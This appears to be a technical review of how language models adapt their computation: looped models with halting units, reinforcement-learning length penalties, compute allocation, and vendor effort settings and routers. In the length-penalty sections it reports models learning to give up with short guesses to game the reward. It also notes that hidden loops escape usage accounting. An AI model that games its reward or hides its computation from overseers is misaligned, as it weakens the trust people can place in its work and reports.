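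With a maximum of two passes and fixed shares, the model reached 43.1% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for a standard transformer with nearly twice as many weights and the same training computation. Part of the advantage came from more data, because the model used less computation per token and Bae and colleagues could train it on 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. When trained on 20 billion tokens, like the standard transformer, it scored 42.9% with 25% less training computation. The models are small and their scores differ by less than a point, so the saving in weights is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

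### Looped language models in 2026

Looped, or recurrent-depth, language models run a shared block several times on each token. The number of loops is a setting that can be changed after training. Geiping and colleagues released a looped model in 2025 that needs no halting unit. According to *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026), the model stops looping on a token once its predictions for that token hardly change from one loop to the next.

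Ouro, another looped model from 2025, has a trained halting unit. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), its developers first trained the model and the unit together, then froze the model and trained only the unit. The second stage used a training signal based on marginal utility, or how much one more loop adds. This is closer to the value of computation than Graves's method.

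Graves's formulas are also still used. *AdaLoop* (2026) builds the running total, remainder and weighted output into an audio language model that makes at most eight passes. Its halting unit takes both the question and the state as input, so it can learn to use fewer passes for identifying a language than for comparing two pitches.

It is less certain whether such units save computation. Wu and colleagues, at Apple, trained looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion weights and up to eight loops per token. During training, they scored one design only on the weighted average of all the loops, much as in ACT. They scored the other on every loop separately, as in PonderNet, with a strong prior towards stopping early. For models with 370 million weights, they compared the average number of loops predicted by the halting unit, the number run per token, and the number needed for a batch of 32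 texts.

| What training scored | Loops predicted | Loops run | Loops for a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all loops | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Every loop, with a strong prior | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The first design saved almost no computation. It stopped processing a token only when the cumulative stopping probability reached 90%, and many tokens had more than 10% on the eighth and last loop. In one illustrative case, a token has an expected 3.7 loops but runs all eight because the last loop has an 18% probability. The 2016 networks that exploited a penalty on expected steps also ran far more steps than their expected number, but this model was trained without such a penalty. Stopping earlier made predictions worse because training had never scored each loop's state on its own.

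In the second design, tokens did stop early, but a server usually generates many texts at once, and every token in a batch has to wait for the slowest. In a batch of 32, the model was 1.6 times as fast as when it ran all eight loops. It would have been 2.3 times as fast if every token had run the average number of loops. Ouro's unit skips about a tenth of the loops at a setting that preserves quality, but a pass over 32 tokens skips only about 1%.

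At the same average number of loops, the second design predicted text better than a looped model without a halting unit, by about 0.02 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error). At the number of loops a batch needs, its lead shrank to about 0.001. Adjusting the number of loops could gain little in any case, since a model trained to run three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight. Generating one text at a time avoids the wait, but even then the halting model did not beat one trained to run about three loops every time.

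These results come from small models and ordinary text prediction, where extra loops helped little. Adaptive halting may help more on problems that need deeper computation. In *RecurTrace* (2026), a looped model with a learned halting unit answered 1,366 of 2,400 maths test items correctly, against 1,313 for the best fixed number of loops at the same average depth. Training did not penalize extra loops, and the comparison used average depth, which can understate the computation a batch needs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a halting unit can direct loops to the questions that need them than that it makes a server cheaper to run.

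### Computation that leaves no text

Reasoning tokens appear in the usage record even when the vendor hides their text, but extra loops only change the model's internal state and add no tokens. A 200-token reply from a model with up to eight loops per token can take anywhere from 200 to 1,600 runs of the shared block, and the record shows 200 tokens regardless. The rule of thumb of 2P operations per token, where P is the number of weights, also undercounts when the block runs more than once, because it counts each weight only once. A shared block with a billion weights uses 2 billion operations per token for one loop and 16 billion for eight.

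Someone inspecting such a model can still count the loops. The software running the model executes each loop, so it can log the number for every token and enforce a maximum. Graves set the maximum at 100 steps in most of his experiments. Customers of a hosted model would depend on the provider for the log, and a single average could mislead them. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the number of loops predicted, the number run and the number a batch needs, along with the stopping threshold and the batch size.

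The step count is little help in working out what the extra steps did. Graves's parity networks reached correct answers with widely differing numbers of steps, and he could only speculate that the faster ones combined larger chunks of the input at each step. The count is also not a reliable sign of difficulty, as the random ID numbers showed.

An inspector with access to the weights can also convert the state after each loop into a prediction of the next token and see where the prediction changes. How well this works depends on how the developer trained the halting unit. In Wu and colleagues' models, reading out only the last loop did not make predictions worse if training had scored every loop. If training had scored only the weighted average, predictions were worse by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the gap between their smallest and largest models. Even an accurate readout shows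 only the token the model would have written had it stopped at that loop, not the computation that led to it.

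## Training a model to choose how long to reason

A halting unit sets how much computation each token gets, but a reasoning model's computation depends mostly on how many tokens it writes before it answers. Developers usually adjust that number with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the text of the higher-scoring ones more likely.

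### Why correct answers alone do not teach brevity

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, point out that a right answer then gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Because the reward ignores length, training favours another 10,000 tokens of checking even if they raise the chance of a right answer only from 90% to 91%.

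The training method can also push a model towards longer answers. Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The original version of GRPO averages this effect over the tokens in an attempt, so each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as much as it would be in a wrong answer of 400. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes runaway length in wrong answers to this averaging.

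The maximum length in training does put some pressure on a model to write shorter answers. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,096 tokens shortened answers without any length penalty, and accuracy generally held steady or improved. An attempt cut off at the limit usually has no final answer to score, so the limit acts as a crude penalty on the longest attempts, while length does not affect the reward for attempts that finish within it.

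### A price on length

A developer can instead subtract a charge for every token, as De Sabbata and colleagues did:

reward = c − w · ℓ

The variable c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length in thousands of tokens, and w is the penalty per thousand tokens. The table gives the expected reward on an easy problem and a hard one for three values of w. The chances of success used to calculate it are invented.

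| Attempt | Tokens | Chance of being right | w = 0 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, short | 500 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| Easy problem, long | 4,000 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Hard problem, guess | 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Hard problem, short | 500 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.00 |
| Hard problem, long | 8,000 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.35 |

With no length penalty, the long attempt scores higher on both problems. At a penalty of 0.01, the model should be brief on the easy problem and reason at length on the hard one, as the developer intended. At 0.1, the best response to the hard problem is a ten-token guess, so the model learns to give up on a problem it could solve almost half the time.

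In this example, any length penalty between about 0.006 and 0.053 gives the desired behaviour, but a developer doesn't know those bounds in advance, and they differ from problem to problem. Giving up and guessing is rational if a thousand tokens really cost a tenth of what a right answer is worth. The problem arises when the penalty in training is higher than the cost users would accept.

Giving up becomes less attractive if the length penalty is limited and applies only to right answers, as in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025). According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), their penalty compares the length of each right answer with the average length of right answers to the same problem. At their largest weight, 0.4, a right answer keeps at least 0.6 of its reward however long it is. The long attempt at the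 hard problem then has an expected reward of at least 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, against at most 0.05 for the short one.

The experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and five penalty weights from 0 to 0.4. On the training problems, the larger penalties cut tokens by up to half, but accuracy stayed at its level before reinforcement learning, without the gain that training would otherwise have brought. Smaller penalties saved fewer tokens and raised accuracy.

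Even a penalty of this kind can count against a right answer. If all eight attempts at a problem are right and their rewards run from 0.7 to 1, the longest ones fall below the group's average and training makes them less likely. DRPO, one of the methods that *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* compares, avoids this by weighting right answers only against each other, which keeps the learning signal for each one positive. Another, ALP, adjusts the penalty based on how often the model solves the problem.

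### Meeting a length stated in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set the amount. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem and used the reward

reward = c − α · |target − tokens written|

with α = 0.0003. A right answer that misses the target by 500 tokens earns 0.85. One that misses by 3,333 tokens earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer of exactly the stated length. With a target of 500 tokens, a wrong answer on time therefore beats a right answer after 4,000 tokens, which earns −0.05. The model is again learning to give up, but this time at a point that the user chose. Because the charge also applies to answers that are too short, the model has to fill the space on an easy problem.

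A second version, L1-Max, treats the target length as a maximum. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.5 + α · (target − tokens written) for a right one, kept between 0 and 1. With the same α, the reward for a right answer is 0.5 at the target, 0.8 at 1,000 tokens under and 0.2 at 1,000 over. A right answer that runs slightly over therefore still scores higher than a wrong one, and the model decides how much to write below the maximum.

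Aggarwal and Welleck took a model with 1.5 billion weights that could already reason about mathematics and trained it on 40,000 maths problems with target lengths between 100 and 4,000 tokens. On maths tests, the average length of its answers was about 3% off the target, but overruns and shortfalls cancel in that average. The typical (root-mean-square) error on a single problem was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. On logic, science and general-knowledge questions, which were not in the training data, the average length was 20–40% off the target.

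At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy on the maths problems was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of budget forcing, in which outside software cuts the reasoning short or extends it. The exact version scored about one point below the same model trained without stated lengths. L1-Max matched that model, sometimes with half the tokens that the exact version used. Phrases of self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512, which suggests that L1 used at least some of the extra length for reasoning.

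*E1* objects to this design because a user who states a number of tokens has to know beforehand how hard the problem is. It proposes training the model to follow a relative level of effort instead, with the number of tokens at the highest level adapting to the problem's difficulty.

### Choosing a mode with the first token

Kassenaar and colleagues let the model choose among three options by beginning its response with one of three words: NoThink (answer as quickly as possible), Short (reason briefly) or Long (reason at length). Because the word is part of the model's output, the same reinforcement learning trains both the reasoning and the choice, without a separate router.

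A right answer in a brief mode earns a premium that shrinks with every token. The software also caps NoThink at 1,024 tokens and Short at 3,000, and counts any answer beyond its mode's cap as wrong. Together these rules give the following rewards for a right answer:

| Tokens after the mode word | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
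| 3,000 | 0 (over the cap) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 0 (over the cap) | 0 (over the cap) | 1.00 |

The NoThink mode gives the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short for those between 800 and 3,000 tokens, and Long for those above 3,000. A wrong answer receives 0 in any mode, and a response without a mode word loses 0.5.

The main obstacle is mode collapse, in which the model comes to choose the same mode for every problem. If one mode does slightly better early in training, the model picks it more often, gets more reward for it and so picks it even more often. Once all the attempts at a problem use that mode, comparing them cannot show whether another mode would have done better.

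In an earlier trial, Kassenaar and colleagues trained a model to choose between two modes, Short and Long, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model settled on one mode within 30 to 50 training steps in every configuration. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and more tokens didn't help with the puzzles the model failed, so it had nothing to gain from choosing between modes. The mode labels also stopped matching the model's behaviour, as it wrote about 1,000 tokens whether it chose Short or Long.

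The maths experiment used three measures to prevent collapse. First, the caps make the mode labels meaningful, because a brief mode now fails on problems that need more room. Second, the software forces some attempts into each mode during the first half of training, so the model tries all of them. Third, a balancing term, which had not prevented the collapse on Countdown, adjusts an attempt's advantage by one third minus its mode's current share of attempts. If NoThink makes up 10% of attempts, a right NoThink answer gains about 0.23. If Short makes up 60%, a wrong Short answer loses about 0.27. The term never penalises a right answer or rewards a wrong one, and it fades out before training ends. Other teams have kept several modes in use by training on worked examples before reinforcement learning, or by training in stages.

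The base model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. After 90 training steps on competition maths problems, it chose NoThink for about 20% of its attempts, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 held-out problems, this training reduced the average number of tokens by 41%, from 4,743 to 2,810, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, from 79.6% to 78.2%.

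To check that the model was not just writing less on everything, Kassenaar and colleagues trained models that used only one mode. Short alone scored 72.7% with 2,030 tokens, and Long alone scored 80.2% with 4,507. Choosing between them at random, in the proportion that averages 2,810 tokens, would score about 75%, so choosing a mode for each problem adds about three points. Although the model never saw the problems' difficulty ratings, its choices tracked them, with NoThink most common on the easiest level and Long on the hardest.

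On two tests outside the training data, the model saved more tokens on the easier problems. It used 13% fewer tokens on problems from AIME, a hard school competition, with little change in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, it used 76% fewer, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.1%, even though shorter reasoning should have been safer on these problems.

### Spending an average budget where it helps most

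A company that serves many requests may care more about total computation than about the length of any one answer. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a constrained optimisation problem: maximise average accuracy while generating an average of no more than B complete answers per question. For each question, the system generates 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers and takes a majority vote.

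The constraint ties all the questions together, since an answer spent on one is not available for another. A standard technique, the Lagrange multiplier, removes the tie by setting a price λ per answer. The system then picks for each question x the number of answers b with the highest value of

accuracy(x, b) − λ · b

This is the same trade-off as in the value of computation, except that the budget determines the penalty on each unit of computation. With a penalty of 0, every question gets the maximum amount of computation. Raising the penalty never increases the average amount used, so a simple search can find the penalty that fits the budget.

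Suppose the budget is an average of two answers per question and there are three questions. The easy question has a 95% chance of a correct vote with one answer and 96% with four. The medium one goes from 50% to 80%, and the hard one stays at 5%. At λ = 0.05, three more answers add a penalty of 0.15, and only the medium question gains more than that. It gets four answers and the others get one each, which meets the budget and gives an accuracy of 60%. Giving every question two answers would yield only about 50%, because two votes can only agree or tie, so the second doesn't improve accuracy.

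These accuracies are available only for questions on which the system has already generated many answers. For new questions, Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the best number from 16 features, such as the length of the question, whether it contains fractions, and how uncertain the model is in a single pass. The language model gets no training, and the classifier acts as a router that chooses the number for it.

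With a budget of three answers per question on competition maths, the method raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to 57.5%, using an average of 2.73 answers. Random allocation scored 53.4% with 2.98 answers, and choosing with full knowledge of the accuracies scored 58.6%. The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 12.8%, compares 55.4% with 49.1% on a smaller model. This overstates the benefit of adapting, because the uniform rule used two answers per question, which are no better than one, and the budget did not allow four. The gain over random allocation is about 8%. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, and the researchers used four-fifths of them to train the classifier.

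An average budget doesn't limit spending on any single question, and it holds only if new questions resemble the old ones. A week of unusually hard requests would push spending above the budget B, and the classifier's mistakes can too. If the classifier is wrong on 9% of questions, about the rate in these experiments, the paper's guarantee allows spending to exceed the budget by up to 1.35 answers per question, although actual spending stayed below it.

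### Predicting the reward and the remaining length

The systems of Zhai and colleagues and of Kassenaar and colleagues set the amount of reasoning before it starts. ZIP-RC, the method in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025), updates the decision while the model writes. At every token, it predicts how good the finished answer will be and how many tokens remain.

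ZIP-RC makes its predictions without an additional pass through the network. The model's vocabulary includes reserved entries that it never writes, and ZIP-RC treats the model's scores for these entries as a grid, where each cell stands for one range of final reward and one range of remaining length. Training adjusts these scores to match the outcomes of the model's own attempts, while a second loss term keeps the text it writes almost unchanged.

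Software then uses the grid to decide which attempts to continue, which to drop and whether to start new ones. It estimates

expected reward of the best attempt − β · [α · total tokens + (1 − α) · tokens in the longest attempt]

and picks the option with the highest value. The developer sets β, the price of computation, and α, which weighs total work against waiting time.

The decision to start a new attempt depends on the whole distribution of rewards, not just the average. Suppose the current attempt is certain to be worth 0.6, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1. The new attempt averages only 0.5, but the better of the two averages 0.75, so starting it gains 0.15 before accounting for the extra computation. If a new attempt were always worth 0.5, starting it would gain nothing. If the software predicts length together with reward, it can finish a doubtful attempt that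 is nearly done and abandon a promising one that would take too long.

Manvi and colleagues trained three models, with 350 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 of the models' own attempts at maths problems. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the largest model scored 65.8% using ZIP-RC with at most eight attempts per problem, against 53.1% using a majority vote among three answers. The strongest alternative, in which the model also learned to grade its finished answers, scored 59.4%. On GSM8K, ZIP-RC beat voting by one point. The methods were nearly equal on a combined measure of waiting time and total computation, but waiting time had nine times the weight, so ZIP-RC could use more tokens overall if it finished sooner.

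The early predictions were rough. The largest model's grid scored 0.46 at the start of an attempt, on a scale where 0 means that the predicted and actual distributions match and 1 means that they do not overlap. Part of that error may come from near misses between neighbouring cells. At the end of an attempt, the model judged correctly whether its answer was right 88% of the time, but it failed to identify 18% of its wrong answers. The gains in accuracy show that even rough forecasts can guide the allocation, but they would be less suitable for promising a user how long an answer will take.

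### When answers become too short

Length training can also make a model's answers too short to reason in. This happened in some runs when Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights under several rewards. In one run, right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, while the length term for wrong answers had a weight of only 0.01. After 400 steps, average length on MATH-500 had fallen from 5,553 tokens to 2,879, and accuracy only from 88.8% to 87.8%. By step 1,200, average length was 901 tokens and accuracy was 65.8%.

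They trace the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the model makes two attempts at a problem, one right and one wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. After the division, their advantages are +1 and −1. If both attempts are wrong and a length penalty gives them rewards of 0 and −0.0001, the advantages are again +1 and −1. A trivial difference in length therefore affects training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

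Lee and colleagues conclude that a developer should never apply a gradual length penalty to wrong answers. Their evidence is suggestive but limited. All three runs that applied this penalty to wrong answers, each with a different weight, collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it. Their printed formula also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, but their explanation assumes the opposite. The arithmetic of the division doesn't depend on that formula, and it applies equally to groups in which every attempt is right.

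NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to overly simple penalties. Its only length penalty is truncation, and it reports answers over 70% shorter with better accuracy than earlier methods. The two explanations overlap. DLER also normalises rewards across the whole batch of problems instead of within each group, which keeps trivial differences small, and Kassenaar and colleagues dropped the division altogether for the same reason. Lee and colleagues kept the division but changed the reward. They give a bonus only to right answers, measure length against a running average of recent right answers, and reduce the pressure to be brief when accuracy drops. This cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with accuracy comparable to the original model's.

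A model can also keep its accuracy at the trained length and still lose the ability to reason at greater length. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, calls this problem length-overfitting. Models trained under a rigid token budget kept truncating their reasoning on complex problems, even when they were allowed many more tokens.

The team's remedy, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. The budgeted phase reduces waste by rewarding a correct answer only if it stays within a token budget for that problem, which the developer sets at the start from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. The budget applies only to problems that the model already solves often enough. If the threshold were 60% and the budget 3,000 tokens, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens would earn no reward on a problem that the model solves 75% of the time, but full reward on one that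 it solves 25% of the time. The other phase has no budget, so the model can write up to the maximum length and stay practised at long reasoning.

On Kimi K2 Thinking, whose base model has about a trillion weights, Toggle cut output by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Training only on maths and programming also shortened answers on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but scores fell slightly. The published comparison is between the model before and after Toggle, so it measures the saving but not how much worse a fixed budget would have done.

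### From small maths models to deployed ones

With small models, researchers can find out which part of a method is responsible for its results. Kassenaar and colleagues trained their router and three single-mode models three times each, and Lee and colleagues compared eleven rewards under identical conditions. Few developers could do the same with a trillion-weight model. Some of the findings follow from the arithmetic of the training method and should hold at any model size. For example, a group of attempts that all use one mode gives no information about the other modes.

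The 25–30% saving on K2 Thinking is well below the 41% and 62% on the small models, though the methods and tests also differ. Small models tend to write unnecessarily long explanations, as Kassenaar and colleagues note, so they have more to cut. Reasoning lengths differ too. L1 was trained with targets of up to 4,000 tokens, while Kimi K2.5 averages about 25,000 on AIME 2025.

All these rewards and Toggle's budgets also depend on a program that can check whether an answer is right. For a legal memo or a product design, the developer has to rely on a learned judge, whose own preference for long or short answers would affect how strongly training penalizes length. Toggle's results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are evidence that brevity carries over to other subjects, but those tests also have known answers.

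These penalties count only tokens or sampled answers. An agent can start an hour-long computation with a 20-token command, and a length penalty would favour that command over spending 2,000 tokens to work out whether the computation was necessary.

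## Effort settings, token budgets and routers in deployed models

Training sets a model's habits before release. After release, customers influence how long it reasons by means of a token budget, a router or an effort setting. A token budget is a developer's limit on how many tokens the model may use for reasoning. A router is separate software that sends each request to a faster or a more thorough model. An effort setting lets a user or developer pick a level such as "low" or "high", and the model decides how much work to do at that level.

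"What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" is an easy request, and "Find the race condition in this program" is a hard one. A race condition is a bug that appears only when two parts of a program run at once and act in the wrong order. To find it, a model may have to read several files and generate thousands of tokens of reasoning.

| Arrangement | Easy request | Hard request |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens | The model reasons briefly or not at all and leaves most of the budget unused | The model aims to finish within 1,024 tokens, which may be too few |
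| Router | A fast model answers | A reasoning model answers, unless the router misjudges the request |
| Medium effort | The model may answer without reasoning | The model reasons, reads files and runs tests, and nobody fixes the amount in advance |

### Token budgets and their withdrawal

Google's sample code for its 2025 Gemini 2.5 models sets a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens for a request to list three famous physicists. In the same code, a budget of 0 turns reasoning off, and −1 lets the model decide how much to reason.

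A developer who sets one token budget for a whole application has to choose it before seeing the requests. If the model stops early on easy requests, the choice mainly affects hard ones. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens gives the model room to find a race condition in code, and adds little to the cost of answering a simple question about the Berlin Wall.

Anthropic withdrew manual budgets in stages. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 need a budget for extended reasoning. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept one, though a future release will remove the option, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview reject it. AWS says that letting the model decide "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget, but gives no figures. Google has also moved away from manual budgets. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, lists the budget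 as deprecated for Gemini 3 and later models, which use levels instead.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. The choice depends on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any intent the user states explicitly. A user could therefore send even a simple question to the reasoning model by adding "think hard about this".

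OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. Suppose the router sends the race-condition request to the fast model, which names the wrong line of code. The router can learn from this if the user notices the error and switches to the reasoning model, but a user who believes the answer provides no such signal. Measured correctness helps only if someone can check the answer. OpenAI's description doesn't include weights for these signals or mention a penalty for using computation, so it doesn't show how the router balanced accuracy against computation.

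Once a user's earlier requests had reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model answered the rest, so the race-condition request could get a weaker model late in the day than in the morning. Developers who used OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls its models, had direct access to the reasoning models and chose which model to use.

OpenAI meant the router to spare users a long menu of models. Within a week of the launch, the company added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings to that menu (Zeff, 2025, *ChatGPT's model picker is back, and it's complicated*). Users could then keep the router or override it.

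### GPT-5.1 and later: the model decides when to reason

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI moved part of the decision about how much to think into the models. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model, can decide when to think before responding, and that GPT-5.1 Thinking adapts how long it thinks to each question. Auto still routes each request to one of the two, but if it mistakenly sends the race-condition request to Instant, Instant can still reason before it answers.

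In the API, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while earlier models default to medium effort, according to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*. A developer who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without setting an effort level would have gone from medium effort to none on every request, including hard ones.

Automatic routing then became less prominent in ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that by GPT-5.4, the main menu offered Instant, Thinking and Pro, and users could turn on the old Auto function in a separate settings menu. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that on the Plus and Pro plans, Instant did not switch to a higher level for complex requests. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" did not change the level either, though the system could still switch automatically for safety reasons. ChatGPT Business kept an optional setting that lets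 the system add thinking while Instant is selected.

In the current version, paying users choose among Instant, Medium, High and, on some plans, Extra High. OpenAI runs all four on GPT-6.2 where it is available, which largely fulfils its 2025 plan to merge its fast model and its reasoning model. Choosing a level is simpler than choosing a number of tokens, but users still have to recognise when a request is hard and raise the level. A Plus subscriber who asks about the race condition with the setting left on Instant may get too little reasoning.

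The model also adapts within each level. OpenAI says that the API's effort setting "guides the model on how much to think" and that the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level. The available levels run from "none" to "max", but OpenAI's November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, do not accept "none", so developers cannot turn off reasoning in these models. A separate "pro" mode makes the model do more work at any level, and OpenAI bills for all the tokens used.

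### Adaptive thinking and effort on Claude models

With what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, the model decides whether to reason and for how long, and the effort setting shifts that decision. Anthropic describes five levels. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple requests such as the Berlin Wall question. At medium it may skip it, and at high it almost always reasons first. At "xhigh" it always reasons deeply, and at "max" it always reasons with no limit on depth. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems at lower levels, but less than at higher ones, so the race-condition request would get some reasoning even at low effort.

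Those descriptions suggest that the top levels waste tokens on easy requests, but Hallie says that Claude generally doesn't use extra tokens on simple tasks at high effort. She adds that Anthropic watches for overthinking in training because it makes the model less effective. Both the descriptions and her account can be true if the model reasons about the Berlin Wall question at high effort but stops after a sentence.

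Anthropic's software writes the effort level into the prompt, and training has taught the model how to behave at each level. Vendors save computation by storing intermediate results for the opening part of a conversation, but changing the effort level alters the prompt and can make those results unusable. In one of Anthropic's examples, the second request reused stored results for 3,546 tokens. The third request changed the effort from high to medium, and the system had to process all 3,546 tokens again. Several newer models let a developer change effort partway through a conversation without losing the stored results.

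The effort level is an input like any other, so wording in the prompt can reinforce or counteract it. A developer can add "Please think hard before responding" to a difficult message, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to a routine one. Anthropic advises setting the effort level first and adding such phrases only if the model still reasons too much or too little.

Effort applies to every token the model generates, including its tool calls and visible reply as well as its reasoning. On the race-condition request, a model at low effort tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations in one call and start work without explaining a plan. At high effort, it may read more files, run more tests and summarise its changes in detail. According to Hallie, effort also affects how far the model gets before it returns to the user. At low effort, it's more likely to ask the user for missing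 information than to spend tokens looking for it.

How much the effort setting changes the visible reply depends on the model. Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and that developers who want shorter ones should ask for them in the prompt. The same effort level can also produce different amounts of work on different models. Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to the older Sonnet 4.6 at high, and the levels on Sonnet 5.5 produce different amounts of thinking from those on Sonnet 5. Anthropic therefore advises developers to test several levels on their own tasks each time they change models.

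### Google's thinking levels

Gemini 3 models also decide how much to reason, which Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* calls dynamic thinking. Developers can adjust this with a thinking level, which according to Google "controls the maximum depth of the model's internal reasoning process" before it responds. The setting is therefore closer to a ceiling than Anthropic's effort setting is. The model can still answer the Berlin Wall question quickly at a high level, but a low level limits how much it can reason about the race condition.

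The ceiling is only approximate. Documentation on Docs.rs, a site for Rust software, lists four levels from minimal to high. At the minimal level, according to the documentation, the model effectively does no thinking for most requests but may still think a little about complex coding tasks. The listed default is medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash and high for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Does "effort" mean the same thing at each vendor?

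Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, concludes that Anthropic's effort setting controls how thoroughly a model acts as well as how much it thinks, while OpenAI's and Google's settings mainly cap how much it thinks. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, found this difference by accident when it ran Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort in a test of web research. The model appeared to ignore instructions to reason thoroughly. At medium effort, it followed the instructions on when and how to search the web.

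Anthropic's documentation supports the first half of this claim, as Mühlbacher points out, and contains similar warnings about later models. Anthropic says that with long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when effort is set to low. Google's "maximum depth" also fits Mühlbacher's description.

The claim fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI defines its setting in terms of thinking, as he says, but describes it as guidance and doesn't call it an upper bound. Its advice also links higher levels to more action, suggesting no reasoning for tasks that don't benefit from chains of tool calls, low effort for tasks that involve search and tools, and "xhigh" for long-running agents. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to use the prompt, not the effort setting, to control how much the model tests its code and how often it hands work to subagents.

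The documentation shows what each vendor intends the setting to do, but the models may behave more alike than the definitions suggest. A model that thinks less may also think of fewer files to open, even if its vendor says the setting applies only to thinking. A researcher could measure the difference by giving each model the same agent task at every level and counting tool calls separately from reasoning tokens. Mühlbacher reports no such counts, so his example shows that low effort can override a developer's instructions on one model, but not how often this happens.

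The names of effort levels don't form a common scale either. At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at "xhigh" with Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Using settings with the same name would not have made the amounts of computation equal.

### Which limits still stop the work

Effort levels, thinking levels and phrases such as "think hard" are advisory. The main hard limit left in Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs is the maximum number of output tokens per request.

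Unlike the effort setting, this limit guarantees a maximum cost for a single reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for Astra, so a standard request limited to 25,000 output tokens can cost at most $1 for output.

Higher effort also calls for a larger hard limit on tokens. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Opus 5 at the top two effort levels, and using the highest possible value, 128,000, when Sonnet 5.5 writes code as an agent. If the race condition takes 10,000 tokens, a limit of 128,000 would stop a runaway response but still let the model use more than twelve times what the task needed.

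Subscriptions also limit total use over a day or a week. Users who reach the limit can sometimes keep working. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT automatically switches users on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort when they run out of their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro.

### A default set for everyone

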